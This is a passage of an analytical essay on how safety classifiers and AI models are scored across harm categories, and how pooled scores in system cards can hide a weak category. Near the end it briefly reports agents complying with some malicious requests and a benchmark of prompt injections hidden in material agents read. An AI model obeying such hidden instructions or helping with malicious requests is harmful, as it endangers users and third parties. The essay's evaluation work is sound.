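Labelling mistakes that barely affect the score of a common category can greatly lower the score of a rare one. Suppose labellers overlooked 10 more messages about minors among the 9,980 negatives, an error rate of 0.1%. A flawless classifier would flag all 30, but 10 of those flags would count as false alarms, so its measured precision would be 20/30 = 0.67. The same error rate among the negatives for hate would lower a flawless classifier's measured precision only to 0.99.

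The opposite mistake distorts recall. If labellers wrongly marked 10 harmless messages as sexual content involving minors, a flawless classifier would appear to miss a third of the category. Dobi and colleagues show that this problem grows quickly as prevalence falls. When 0.1% of items are violations and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the items labelled as violations are harmless.

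They correct prevalence estimates with a formula from medical screening:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the labeller's false-positive rate and r is its recall. If the measured prevalence is 0.2%, f is 0.1% and r is 0.9, the true prevalence is about 0.11%. The correction works only if f is estimated accurately, which requires checking many negatives. Showing that f is below 0.1% requires checking 2,995 negatives and finding no errors, by the same formula that gave 299 positives for recall.

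Label errors don't explain every bad score, though. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews 1,420 of its guard's apparent failures on English benchmarks. Only 3% of the guard's flags on messages labelled safe were label errors, so nearly all were real false alarms. Those benchmarks contain many harmful messages, and label errors could make up a much larger share of such flags for a rare category in ordinary traffic.

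Reviewing only the failures also biases the guard's score upward, because each corrected label can only improve it. Mistakes that the guard and the labellers share remain in the test. To search more broadly for errors in their training data, Markov and colleagues split it in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to check the other half. If an audit found that more than 30% of the disputed labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed messages.

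Language models now label many tests, which makes large samples affordable but can introduce systematic errors. Arawjo found that high agreement with human labels doesn't make it safe to analyse a model's labels as if they were correct. The recommended correction compares the model's labels with human labels on a random subset, for which Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels. If only 0.2% of messages belong to a category, 15 random messages would almost certainly include none of them. Testers would need far more human labels or a sampling method designed for rare categories.

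### Synthetic examples and pooling over time

Writing new examples is the quickest way to reach 299 positives. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate their first examples of self-harm and extremely graphic violence, and people then labelled them. When the researchers instead assumed that each text matched its prompt and added twice as many of these examples as real ones, the model got worse.

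The same assumption can invalidate a test. Rashid and colleagues found that 2% of the self-harm queries in their human review were about mental health in general. If a test of 299 positives had the same share of irrelevant messages, a flawless classifier would be marked as missing about six positives, and the test couldn't support a recall of 0.99. Automatic ratings of chatbot answers were even less reliable, with errors in 60 of the 700 cases that people checked.

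Synthetic messages may also resemble one another. The formulas in this section assume independent items, but 299 variations on one template may be little more informative than a single message. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore such clusters are too narrow. Even a varied set measures recall only on the kinds of messages its writers thought of.

Pooling real messages over time avoids these problems but is slow. A platform that labels 10,000 random messages a week would collect 299 positives in 15 weeks at a prevalence of 0.2%, but would need more than three years at 0.017%. Pinterest pools daily estimates into weekly ones for rare violations. If each day's errors were independent, a seven-day average would have a standard error about 2.6 times smaller than a single day's estimate, but changes in topics or labelling can last several days and make the improvement smaller.

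The classifier may also change while the platform is collecting messages. Testers can solve this problem by running the current version on all the stored positives, although the oldest messages may not resemble what people write today.

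## Would a severity-weighted or worst-category score do better?

Testers who want a single number can get one that is more sensitive to a failing category by giving severe categories more weight in the average or by reporting only the lowest category recall. In the running example, such scores range from 0.20 to 0.47, compared with 0.933 for micro-F1. But people disagree about the weights, and the lowest of a dozen recalls is often low by chance. A separate pass mark for each category stops strong categories from making up for a weak one, but it requires a lot of test data.

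### Five ways to combine the same recalls

The classifier's recalls are 0.95 for hate, 0.90 for violence and 0.20 for sexual content involving minors. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20)^(1/3) = 0.56. A severity-weighted mean multiplies each recall by a weight, adds the products and divides by the sum of the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 5, it is (1 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.20) / 8 = 0.47.

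The last column of the table shows a test with twelve categories, eleven with a recall of 0.95 and one with a recall of 0.20. The weighted means in that column give the failing category a weight of 5 or 20 and every other category a weight of 1.

| Score | Running example | Finds none of the 20 | Twelve categories, one at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Geometric mean | 0.56 | 0 | 0.83 |
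| Weighted mean (1, 2, 5) | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Weighted mean (1, 3, 20) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The geometric mean is zero if any recall is zero, so it always reveals a total failure. But it changes sharply when a recall rises just above zero. In the twelve-category test, it would be 0 if the classifier found none of 20 positives in the failing category and 0.74 if it found one. Only the minimum recall stays at 0.20 however many good categories the test includes.

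None of the five scores measures false alarms, so testers have to either set an acceptable false-alarm rate before they compare recalls or apply the same formulas to F1.

### Where severity weights could come from

Severity weights can come from expert judgment. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built an example test of how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems. They used expert judgment to convert the four levels of a clinical scale to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the top level counts ten times as much as the lowest harmful one.

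The law can help rank harm categories by severity, but it seldom provides numerical weights. The American reporting duty sets child sexual abuse material apart from hate speech, but it doesn't specify how many missed hate messages are as bad as one missed report.

The harm per miss can sometimes be estimated in dollars. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform. They multiply the model's failure rate in a test (0.6%) by the share of relevant queries (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. This gives roughly $14,000 a year, which they present only as an order of magnitude. The method works for copyright because courts award damages for infringement, but there is no comparable price for failing to report the abuse of a child.

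Testers could also ask the public how severe each kind of harm is. For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content. For each kind they saw, participants named a fine for the person who posted it and an amount Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any number instead of choosing from a five-point scale.

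In every country surveyed, perceived severity grew exponentially from the mildest kind of content to the worst, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 probably understate how much worse people consider the top category. But countries differed significantly on which content was worst, so a global platform can't simply take one set of weights from the survey.

*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks, raises a more basic objection. A weighted mean requires a number for how much worse one harm is than another. People may readily agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, yet disagree about how much worse. The framework therefore uses only the order of harms.

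The distances between severity weights can determine which classifier scores higher, even when the weights rank the categories in the same order. Suppose another classifier has recalls of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30. With weights of 1, 2 and 5, it scores slightly lower than the classifier in the running example (0.46 against 0.47). With weights of 1, 3 and 20, it scores higher (0.37 against 0.32).

Published severity weights often have little justification. Yu and colleagues found 36 AI safety benchmarks that grade severity, and only 14 of them include a principled reason for the grades. Some benchmarks have a language model grade severity, as *MME-Safety* (2026) does on a scale from 0 to 10.

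### Why multiplying by prevalence can bury the category again

Risk analysts usually multiply severity by likelihood. On a test set, the equivalent is to multiply each category's weight by its number of positives. Weights of 1, 3 and 20 then become 800, 540 and 400, and the score in the running example rises from 0.32 to 0.76. With weights of 1, 2 and 5, it rises from 0.47 to 0.88. If violence kept its weight of 3, sexual content involving minors would need a weight of 67 to make up half of the total weight.

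A weighted mean of recalls treats individual messages very unequally. If hate messages have a weight of 1 and messages about minors have a weight of 20, finding one more message about a minor raises the score as much as finding 800 more hate messages. Few people who choose a weight of 20 would intend that. If the weight is supposed to describe the harm of one miss, the tester has to multiply it by the number of misses.

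One version measures how well the classifier detects severe content, and the other measures how much of the total harm it stops. A tester who wants to measure the second can keep the weak category visible by reporting the missed harm by category, which is far more informative than the score alone. In the running example, the score is 0.76, and the misses add up to 40 × 1 + 18 × 3 + 16 × 20 = 414 units of harm, of which 320, or 77%, come from sexual content involving minors.

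How common each harm category is can vary even more in real use than in a test. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate in each category by how often people ask for such content in a collection of real chats. For Claude 3 Haiku, this gives about 1 failure in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. A developer who ranked categories by these figures would put hate and toxicity ahead of self-harm, unless they counted a self-harm failure as more than six times as bad.

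Exposure can also outweigh differences between models. In the test on teenagers' mental health, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the relevant use and Claude 3%. The estimate is useful for deciding where to intervene first, but it is little help in judging which model is safer to talk to.

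### Expected-harm scores

Mathur, Chakraborty and colleagues propose a severity-weighted score for moderation in *Harm-Asymmetric Selective Moderation*. They sort posts into five kinds of cyberbullying and give a weight of 3 to revenge porn and cyberstalking, 2 to doxing (publishing someone's private details) and sexual harassment, and 1 to slut shaming. Their Expected Harm Score is

EHS = (1/n) × Σ (weight of the true category, if the classifier was wrong and no human reviewed the post)

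where n is the number of posts, and lower is better. On 380 test posts, the score was 0.187 without any human review. It was 0.047 when posts below a single confidence threshold went to reviewers, and 0.018 with stricter thresholds for the more severe categories.

Much of the last improvement came from extra human work. The stricter policy sent 41.3% of posts to reviewers, compared with 12.6% under the single threshold. All 72 revenge porn posts went to reviewers, so that category would have contributed nothing to the score even if the classifier had mislabelled every one. This is a reasonable way to protect victims, but the score then describes the whole moderation system and can't be used to judge the classifier.

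It's unclear from the paper whether separate thresholds are better for the same amount of human review. Mathur and colleagues report that a single threshold would score 0.021 with 41.3% of posts under review and 0.018 with 29.2%. These results can't both be right, because sending more posts to reviewers can't add automated errors.

They also report that the policy's score stays at 0.018 under three sets of weights, which they attribute to the absence of automated errors in the most severe categories. But their breakdown includes one such error, in cyberstalking, and two in sexual harassment. Those three errors should give a score of 0.008 with equal weights and 0.024 with weights of 5, 2 and 1.

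A severity-weighted score still averages over posts, so a common category can outweigh a rare one. If sexual content involving minors has a weight of 3 and hate has a weight of 1, the classifier in the running example would get the same score if it missed all four of the messages involving minors that it now catches but caught 12 more hate messages.

Researchers use similar products to score the answers of AI models. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of scientific misuse, defines the harm of an answer as

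harm = H × R × (E + N) / 8

Here H is the severity of the request from 1 to 5, and R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. E is how usable the answer is and N is how much new risk it adds, each rated from 1 to 4. A barely useful answer to a severity-5 request scores 5 × 2/8 = 1.25, less than the 2.00 for a fully useful answer to a severity-2 request.

A score that multiplies the rate of harmful answers by their average severity can be the same for frequent mild failures and rare serious ones. If severity is scored from 0 to 100, a model that answers half of all harmful requests with a severity of 10 has an expected harm of 5, and so does one that answers 5% of them with a severity of 100. To address this, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports the rate and average severity alongside their product.

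### Scores for rare or severe classes only

Another option is to score only the rare categories. In *Curiosity Meets Cooperation*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort labels by frequency, put those past a cutoff in the "tail", and report F1 on the tail as Rare-F1. Their training method, which rewards a model for getting rare labels right, raised Rare-F1 by up to 4.3% over the best competing method.

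The cutoff matters a lot when there are few categories. In the running example, a tail containing only sexual content involving minors would have an F1 of 0.32, and also including the violence category would raise the mean to 0.61. Rarity is also a poor guide to severity, as OpenAI's traffic sample showed.

Testers can avoid both problems by naming the severe class in advance and reporting its recall. Researchers in other safety fields don't always do this. In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) use 1,477 crash reports to predict how badly people are hurt in automated vehicle crashes. They warn that a model can have acceptable overall accuracy and still fail to identify the most safety-relevant cases. Yet their abstract highlights two averages over the injury classes and recall for minor injuries, but not recall for the class covering moderate and worse injuries.

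### The worst category

A worst-category score needs no weights, and machine learning researchers have used this kind of score for years to check how models treat different groups of people. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests on realistic data, includes a toxicity classifier for comments on news articles. It reports the classifier's accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. Overall accuracy was 92.2%, but accuracy in the worst group was 56.0%. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) describes a newer experiment on the same data, in which the worst group was non-toxic comments that mention Black people. The model got 44.0% of them right and wrongly flagged the rest.

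Developers can also train a model to do well on the group where it performs worst. In *WILDS*, this raised worst-group accuracy on the comments from 56.0% to 70.0% but brought no improvement on the other nine datasets.

Random variation distorts the minimum more than it distorts an average. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 0.90 in each of twelve categories, and the test has 20 positives for each. A given category has a 13.3% chance of showing a recall of 0.80 or less, and the chance that at least one of the twelve does is 1 − 0.867¹² = 82%. The lowest recall would average about 0.78, so a classifier that is equally good in every category would appear to have a weak one. With 300 positives in each category, the lowest recall would average about 0.87.

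Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied this effect in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups and tested six common measures of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst. All six exaggerated the differences, and the exaggeration grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A developer might then work on a problem that doesn't exist, or wrongly conclude that a model with more categories performs less evenly across them.

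Some testers reduce the noise by leaving out small groups. *Fisher-Glass Learning* requires at least 100 examples in each group, and *meval* (2025), a toolbox for medical AI, lets users set their own limit. Leaving out small groups would be a serious mistake for rare harms. With a limit of 100, the running example would lose its 20 messages about minors, and its minimum would rise from 0.20 to 0.90.

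Leaving out categories for other reasons can have the same effect. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which describes a content-safety model, reports one average with spam and one without, because spam labels are especially ambiguous. Publishing both is better than publishing only the average without spam.

Reporting a low percentile instead of the worst score is another way to reduce noise. For a model that predicts ratings from product reviews, *WILDS* uses the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, which was 53.8% when the average was 71.9%. This makes sense with thousands of reviewers, but with a dozen harm categories it could leave out the one that fails.

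### A pass mark for each category

A tester can set a minimum recall for each category instead of combining the recalls, and pass only classifiers that meet every minimum. Better detection of hate then can't compensate for missed messages about minors. The tester can also set higher minimums for severe categories without deciding how many missed hate messages are equivalent to one missed message about a minor.

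The tester still has to allow for chance. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to do this for small demographic groups in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. Both start with a confidence interval for each group. The "pessimist" score is the lowest of the lower ends, and the "optimist" score is the lowest of the upper ends. With Wilson intervals at 95% confidence on each side, the running example has a pessimist score of 0.09 and an optimist score of 0.38, so the classifier would fail any sensible pass mark under either rule.

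The optimist's rule passes a classifier unless the test proves it is bad, which gives developers a reason to collect less data. If the test had only five messages about minors and the classifier found one, recall would still be 0.20, but the optimist's bound for that category would rise to 0.56.

The pessimist's rule encourages developers to collect more data, but good classifiers often fail it. Proving a recall above 0.95 takes at least 59 positives without a miss, and a classifier with a true recall of 0.99 would miss at least one of the 59 about 45% of the time. Testing more categories makes failure more likely. A classifier with an independent 95% chance of passing each of twelve categories would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. For severe categories the pessimist's rule is still the better choice, since the developer can correct a false failure by testing more messages, while a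 false pass may go unnoticed.

Himmelreich and colleagues also criticize a 2018 proposal that relaxes the standard for small groups by multiplying each group's shortfall by its share of the population. If the largest permitted product is 0.01, a model can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up under 1% of the population and still pass. Sexual content involving minors is 0.2% of the messages in the running example, so a classifier could miss all of it and still pass under this rule.

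### Failures inside a category

Neither a pass mark nor a minimum reveals a problem in part of a category. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one.

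A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients whom doctors had already treated. Untreated patients are in much more danger, but 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test had a drain, so the overall result mostly reflected those cases. In another dataset, a model found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

The same thing could easily happen in a safety test. If 80% of self-harm messages are explicit and a classifier finds all of them but only half of the indirect ones, its recall for self-harm is 0.90. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that harm categories contain distinct groups. Prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" in one benchmark split into clusters such as practical planning and role-play.

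Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups:

- Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. This is how the researchers found the weakness on subtle fractures, but it misses any subgroup that the experts don't think of.
- A reviewer can look for patterns in the model's errors. This revealed the problem with chest drains, though a reviewer may overlook a rare subgroup.
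- An algorithm can group similar items and compare error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error group and 84% of those in a low-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method separated almost nothing.

According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the subgroups where medical models fail often don't match the information hospitals record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that grouping images by a model's internal representation may fail because training teaches the model to ignore the differences the tester is looking for.

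### One number or a table?

A single number is sometimes necessary. Lum and colleagues point out that a developer may have hundreds or thousands of candidate models, and nobody can compare that many charts by eye. Automated training needs a numerical target, and a buyer with several bids needs a way to rank them. For these purposes, a severity-weighted mean with published weights is clearly better than micro-F1.

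A table of recalls by category is better for deciding whether to use a classifier. The operators of a game for teenagers and a news site would weight the categories differently, and each can apply their own weights to the table. Neither can recover the individual recalls from a weighted mean. For example, with weights of 1, 2 and 5, recalls of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.47 give the same 0.47 as the running example, but they describe a classifier that is mediocre in every category.

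A developer can also first reject every candidate that misses a category's pass mark, then rank the rest by a single score. The choice of score then matters much less, because no remaining candidate has a failing category that the score could hide.

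## What do AI developers and benchmarks publish by category?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety results for separate harm categories when they release a model, but some of their most prominent numbers combine many categories. Anthropic's main score for harmful requests covers 16 policy areas, so a model could give harmful help with most requests in one area and still score about 95%. OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as many violations in total as the previous model, but 40% more prohibited sexual content.

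### What the system cards contain

Developers publish these results in system cards, which describe a new model and the safety tests run on it. Most of the tests score the model's own answers, not those of a separate guard model. The table covers tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

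| Test | Results shown | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, difficult prompts | A score for each category | The model without system-level safeguards |
| OpenAI, forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol | Violations per 100,000 conversation turns, by category | The model's answers |
| OpenAI, users under 18 (Astra only) | Six category scores | The model with its protections for teenagers |
| Anthropic, single harmful requests | One rate over 16 areas, plus separate rates for a few areas | The model without production safeguards |
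| Anthropic, long conversations | A rate for each area | The model without production safeguards |
| Anthropic, cyberattack classifiers | One recall over all cyber categories | The deployed safeguards |

The choice of what to test can change which model looks safer. When Anthropic tested its models through the API, the interface that other companies build on, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and Claude Opus 5 to 96.34%. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) raised the rates to 99.53% for Fable 5.1 and 98.54% for Claude Opus 5. The API figures are more relevant to a company that builds on the API without writing its own safety instructions.

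### OpenAI's difficult prompts

Both OpenAI cards give category scores on a set of difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI introduced this test because models had become so good at an older one that it no longer showed progress. It built the new test around cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

A category's score therefore depends heavily on how difficult its prompts are, so a low score doesn't prove that the model handles that category worse than others. The scores are better suited to comparing models within a category. Even then, a test built around older models' failures contains few of the requests those models handled well, so it can miss a new model's failures on those requests.

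In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests because they overlapped. Merging avoids counting the same weakness twice, but a decline on hate could now go unnoticed if the model improved on harassment. OpenAI also renamed the violence test "gore" without changing its content, so a reader comparing cards might mistake it for a new category. Gore was the only category in which the GPT-5.6 models didn't perform similarly to earlier ones, and an average over all categories could have hidden the difference.

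In the Astra card, OpenAI calls the score the "safe completion rate" and applies it to the model's actions as well as its answers. It reports that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. On image inputs, however, Astra did worse on hate. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but unless the test was large, that is weak evidence that Astra is no worse than Sol in this category.

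OpenAI's Astra card uses its most informative format for jailbreaks, reporting separate refusal rates for biological, violent and cybersecurity requests, each with a 95% confidence interval. Readers can see where the model is weak and how certain each result is. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so a high score is less likely to reflect only performance on familiar attacks.

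OpenAI's scores for users under 18 cover self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, so the scores are a better guide to what a teenager would see than those from the tests on difficult prompts, provided OpenAI recognizes the user as a teenager.

### Forecasting violations in ordinary use

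For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also estimated how often each kind of violation would occur in ordinary use. It took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. An automated system labelled the new answers for prohibited content. OpenAI ran the same simulation with GPT-5.5 and compared the two, so that errors common to both would largely cancel out.

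The forecast for harassment was 8.6 violations per 100,000 conversation turns. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% of turns to 0.07%, or about 20 more violations per 100,000 turns. Prohibited mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%, or about 10 fewer per 100,000, a decrease of roughly 40% before rounding. The total hardly shows these changes, and it counts a sexual story and a dangerous reply to a suicidal user equally.

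OpenAI found no other significant changes, but it's much harder to detect a change in a rare category than in a common one. It used a two-sided test at a significance level of 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂ with such a test, the number of turns needed for each model is approximately

n = 6.18 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The table applies this formula to a 40% rise at three starting rates.

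| Violations per 100,000 turns | After a 40% rise | Turns needed for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 190,000 |
| 8.6 | 12.0 | 1.1 million |
| 1 | 1.4 | 9.3 million |

A simulation large enough to detect the rise in sexual content could therefore easily miss the same relative rise in harassment, and would almost certainly miss it in a category with one violation per 100,000 turns. Finding no significant change is good evidence that the violation rate held steady in common categories, but not in rare ones.

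The two changes OpenAI found could also be partly due to chance, because it didn't correct for testing many categories. With ten independent tests at this level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be up to 65%. A lenient standard is still sensible, since overlooking a real increase is worse than investigating a false alarm.

OpenAI warns that the automated labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour. If the labeller wrongly marked 5 harmless answers in every 100,000 as harassment, only 3.6 of the 8.6 violations forecast per 100,000 would be real. If the real rate then doubled to 7.2, the measured rate would rise from 8.6 to 12.2, or by 42%. Labelling errors can therefore make a large increase in a rare category of violation look moderate.

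The simulation also excludes conversations with images and those of users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It covers only Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, so it can't reveal problems in the two smaller ones. And because the new model writes only the last answer, the simulation can't show whether the model would gradually lead a conversation somewhere harmful.

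OpenAI compared simulated rates with real ones for GPT-5.5. They typically differed by a factor of 1.2, and by more in rarer categories, which OpenAI considers mostly consistent with noise. That is accurate enough for the method to be useful, but the model safety section of the Astra card contains no such forecast, so readers can't tell from it whether the increase in sexual content continued.

### What Anthropic's overall rate can hide

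Anthropic tests single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Its overall rate is the share of all prompts for which the response didn't facilitate the requested harm. This is a pooled score, like the micro-average.

Fable 5.1's harmless rate through the API was 94.67%, so 5.33% of its responses were harmful. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts and all the failures were in one area, that area's harmless rate would be about 15% (1 − 16 × 0.0533). Anthropic gives separate rates for child safety (99.90%), suicide and self-harm (99.30%) and disordered eating (95.69%). If these are among the 16 areas, the rate for another area could still be as low as about 20%.

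The actual results are probably much less extreme. Anthropic says most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 percentage points lower overall, so if all 16 categories had the same number of prompts, its rate for illegal substances would be at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's. Readers have to work this out themselves and can't check the assumption, whereas a table of the 16 rates would show the difference directly.

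Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for much of the drop. In one case, the model refused to give a dose for injection but described how to make injecting safer. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use, and Anthropic grades this test strictly so that it can see more kinds of failure. The rate may therefore exaggerate the danger, but readers can judge that more easily when the area has its own score.

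On claude.ai, the overall rate of 99.53% rules out a very weak area if we again assume equal numbers in each area, because none could then have a harmless rate below 92%. But the overall rate also combines seven languages, which with 16 areas makes 112 combinations. If these were equal in size, Fable 5.1 could give harmful help with half of the requests in one combination, such as weapons requests in Hindi, and still reach 99.53%.

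### Single requests and long conversations

The largest gaps in Anthropic's results are between single requests and long conversations. To test long conversations, policy experts define a simulated user's personality, goals and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. A conversation counts as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The table shows the results for the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

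| Area | Single requests, API | Conversations, API | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Election integrity | 99.67% | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The 99.30% figure does not show that the model handled four in ten self-harm conversations inappropriately. Part of the difference arises because errors accumulate over a conversation. If a model responds well on 95% of turns and its errors are independent, it gets through ten turns without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

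The two tests also have different standards. A single response passes if it doesn't facilitate harm, while each kind of conversation has its own grading rules. Some weaknesses Anthropic found in self-harm conversations were fairly subtle, such as acknowledging that self-harm can bring relief. These statements appeared in responses that discouraged self-harm and pointed the user to human support. So the 60% doesn't mean the model encouraged self-harm in the other 40% of conversations.

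Anthropic advises against comparing conversation scores across areas because the grading rules differ. Readers can compare models within an area, but the margins of error are wide. A margin of 14 points at a rate of 60% implies a sample of about 50 conversations. With 50 conversations per model, two models would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Mythos 5.1 (60%) and Mythos 5 (54%) differ by 6 points.

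The election tests are easier to check because Anthropic gives their size in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. They have 300 harmful requests, 300 harmless ones and 120 conversations. Mythos 5.1's score of 99.67% is therefore one failure in 300. The published margin of 0.66 points puts the top of the interval above 100%, which suggests that Anthropic used the simple formula, which is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. A Wilson interval would run from 98.1% to 99.9%.

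The 120 election conversations come from 12 scenarios, each run ten times. The margin of 5 points fits treating all 120 as independent. But if the model fails one run of a scenario, it is probably more likely to fail the others. If all ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 12 independent results and the margin would be about 17 points. The true uncertainty is probably between the two.

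Changes to the tests also make a category harder to follow over time. On single election requests through the API, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.33% in the July card and 100% in the September one. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates. In September it also replaced its test on influence operations with a broader one that counts partial help as harmful, so older scores in that area can't be compared with new ones. Both developers include older models in their new tables, so readers can compare models within one table, which is much safer than comparing scores from different cards.

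### Classifiers and agents

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop Fable 5.1 from helping with cyberattacks. A probe first checks the model's internal activity and picks out traffic related to cybersecurity. A second classifier, itself a language model, then helps decide whether to block the conversation. Requests that the probe misses never reach the second classifier, so the whole system's recall can't be higher than the probe's.

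Anthropic reports a single recall, pooled over all cyber categories. Fable 5.1's classifiers had a recall of 100% on this test, so pooling can't hide a weak category here, because one missed example in any category would have lowered the total. The number of examples still matters, though, and if a future version had a recall of 99%, readers would need the results for each category.

Two tests of AI agents have less reassuring totals. In the first, Anthropic gave Claude Code, its programming agent, 61 malicious requests ten times each, including requests for malware, code to overload websites and secret monitoring software. The model Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. The rate would be about the same if it never refused six of the requests and always refused the rest. Those six could be spread over all the kinds of attack or make up most of one kind.

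In the second test, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of 112 harmful computer tasks and failed to refuse the other 16. The tasks cover surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. If the three areas were about equal in size and all 16 failures were in surveillance, the refusal rate for surveillance would be about 57%.

### Two benchmarks with a single score

A benchmark's overall score can also depend on which categories a model was tested on. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, worked with model developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards to build a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Each attack hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads during a task. The headline figure is the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

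For Fable 5.1, this probability was 1.0% after 15 attempts. It was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. These figures imply that computer use has roughly a fifth of the weight in the overall probability. If all three settings were weighted equally, the overall probability would be about 1.5%.

Another model in the comparison, Qwen 3.8, wasn't tested on computer use, so its overall score leaves out the setting where Fable 5.1 was weakest. A reader who saw only the totals would think the two scores covered the same settings. The comparison also mixes models with whole systems, because Anthropic's classifiers were switched on and passed about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model.

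The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic also uses, can hide problems in another way, because opposite errors can cancel out in its overall bias score. Its questions are about people who differ in age, race, gender, disability and other attributes. The score is positive if a model's errors tend to follow stereotypes and negative if they tend to go against them. A model that scores +5% on age and −5% on an equal number of questions about disability would score zero overall.

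Mythos 5.1 had an average bias score of −0.91% on questions that contain enough information for a definite answer. It got 89.9% of these right, so the other 10.1% could include opposite biases for different groups that cancel out in the average. On questions where the right answer is "unknown", its accuracy was almost exactly 100%, which leaves very little room for hidden bias. A signed average is fairly safe to rely on when accuracy is close to perfect, but otherwise it needs a breakdown by attribute.

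### What the short summaries leave out

Many readers see only a summary of these results. OpenAI's separate safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and refers readers to the full card for details. That could be true even if the model had become worse in one category.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has a more useful summary. It describes overall performance as broadly comparable to that of Opus 5, but identifies declines on illegal substances in single requests and on surveillance and influence operations in long conversations. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to agents at the lowest rate of the models tested. The summary shows readers where to look in the full card, but doesn't give the size of the declines.

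Even a full set of category scores is hard to judge without a pass mark. OpenAI calls the rise in sexual content acceptable because the rate "remains low" and the model meets the company's "safety bar", but doesn't state the highest rate it would have accepted. In its November card, Anthropic concluded that its newest model hadn't reached the second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about this card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asking what result would have led to the opposite conclusion.

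## Which reporting rules would make a weak category visible?

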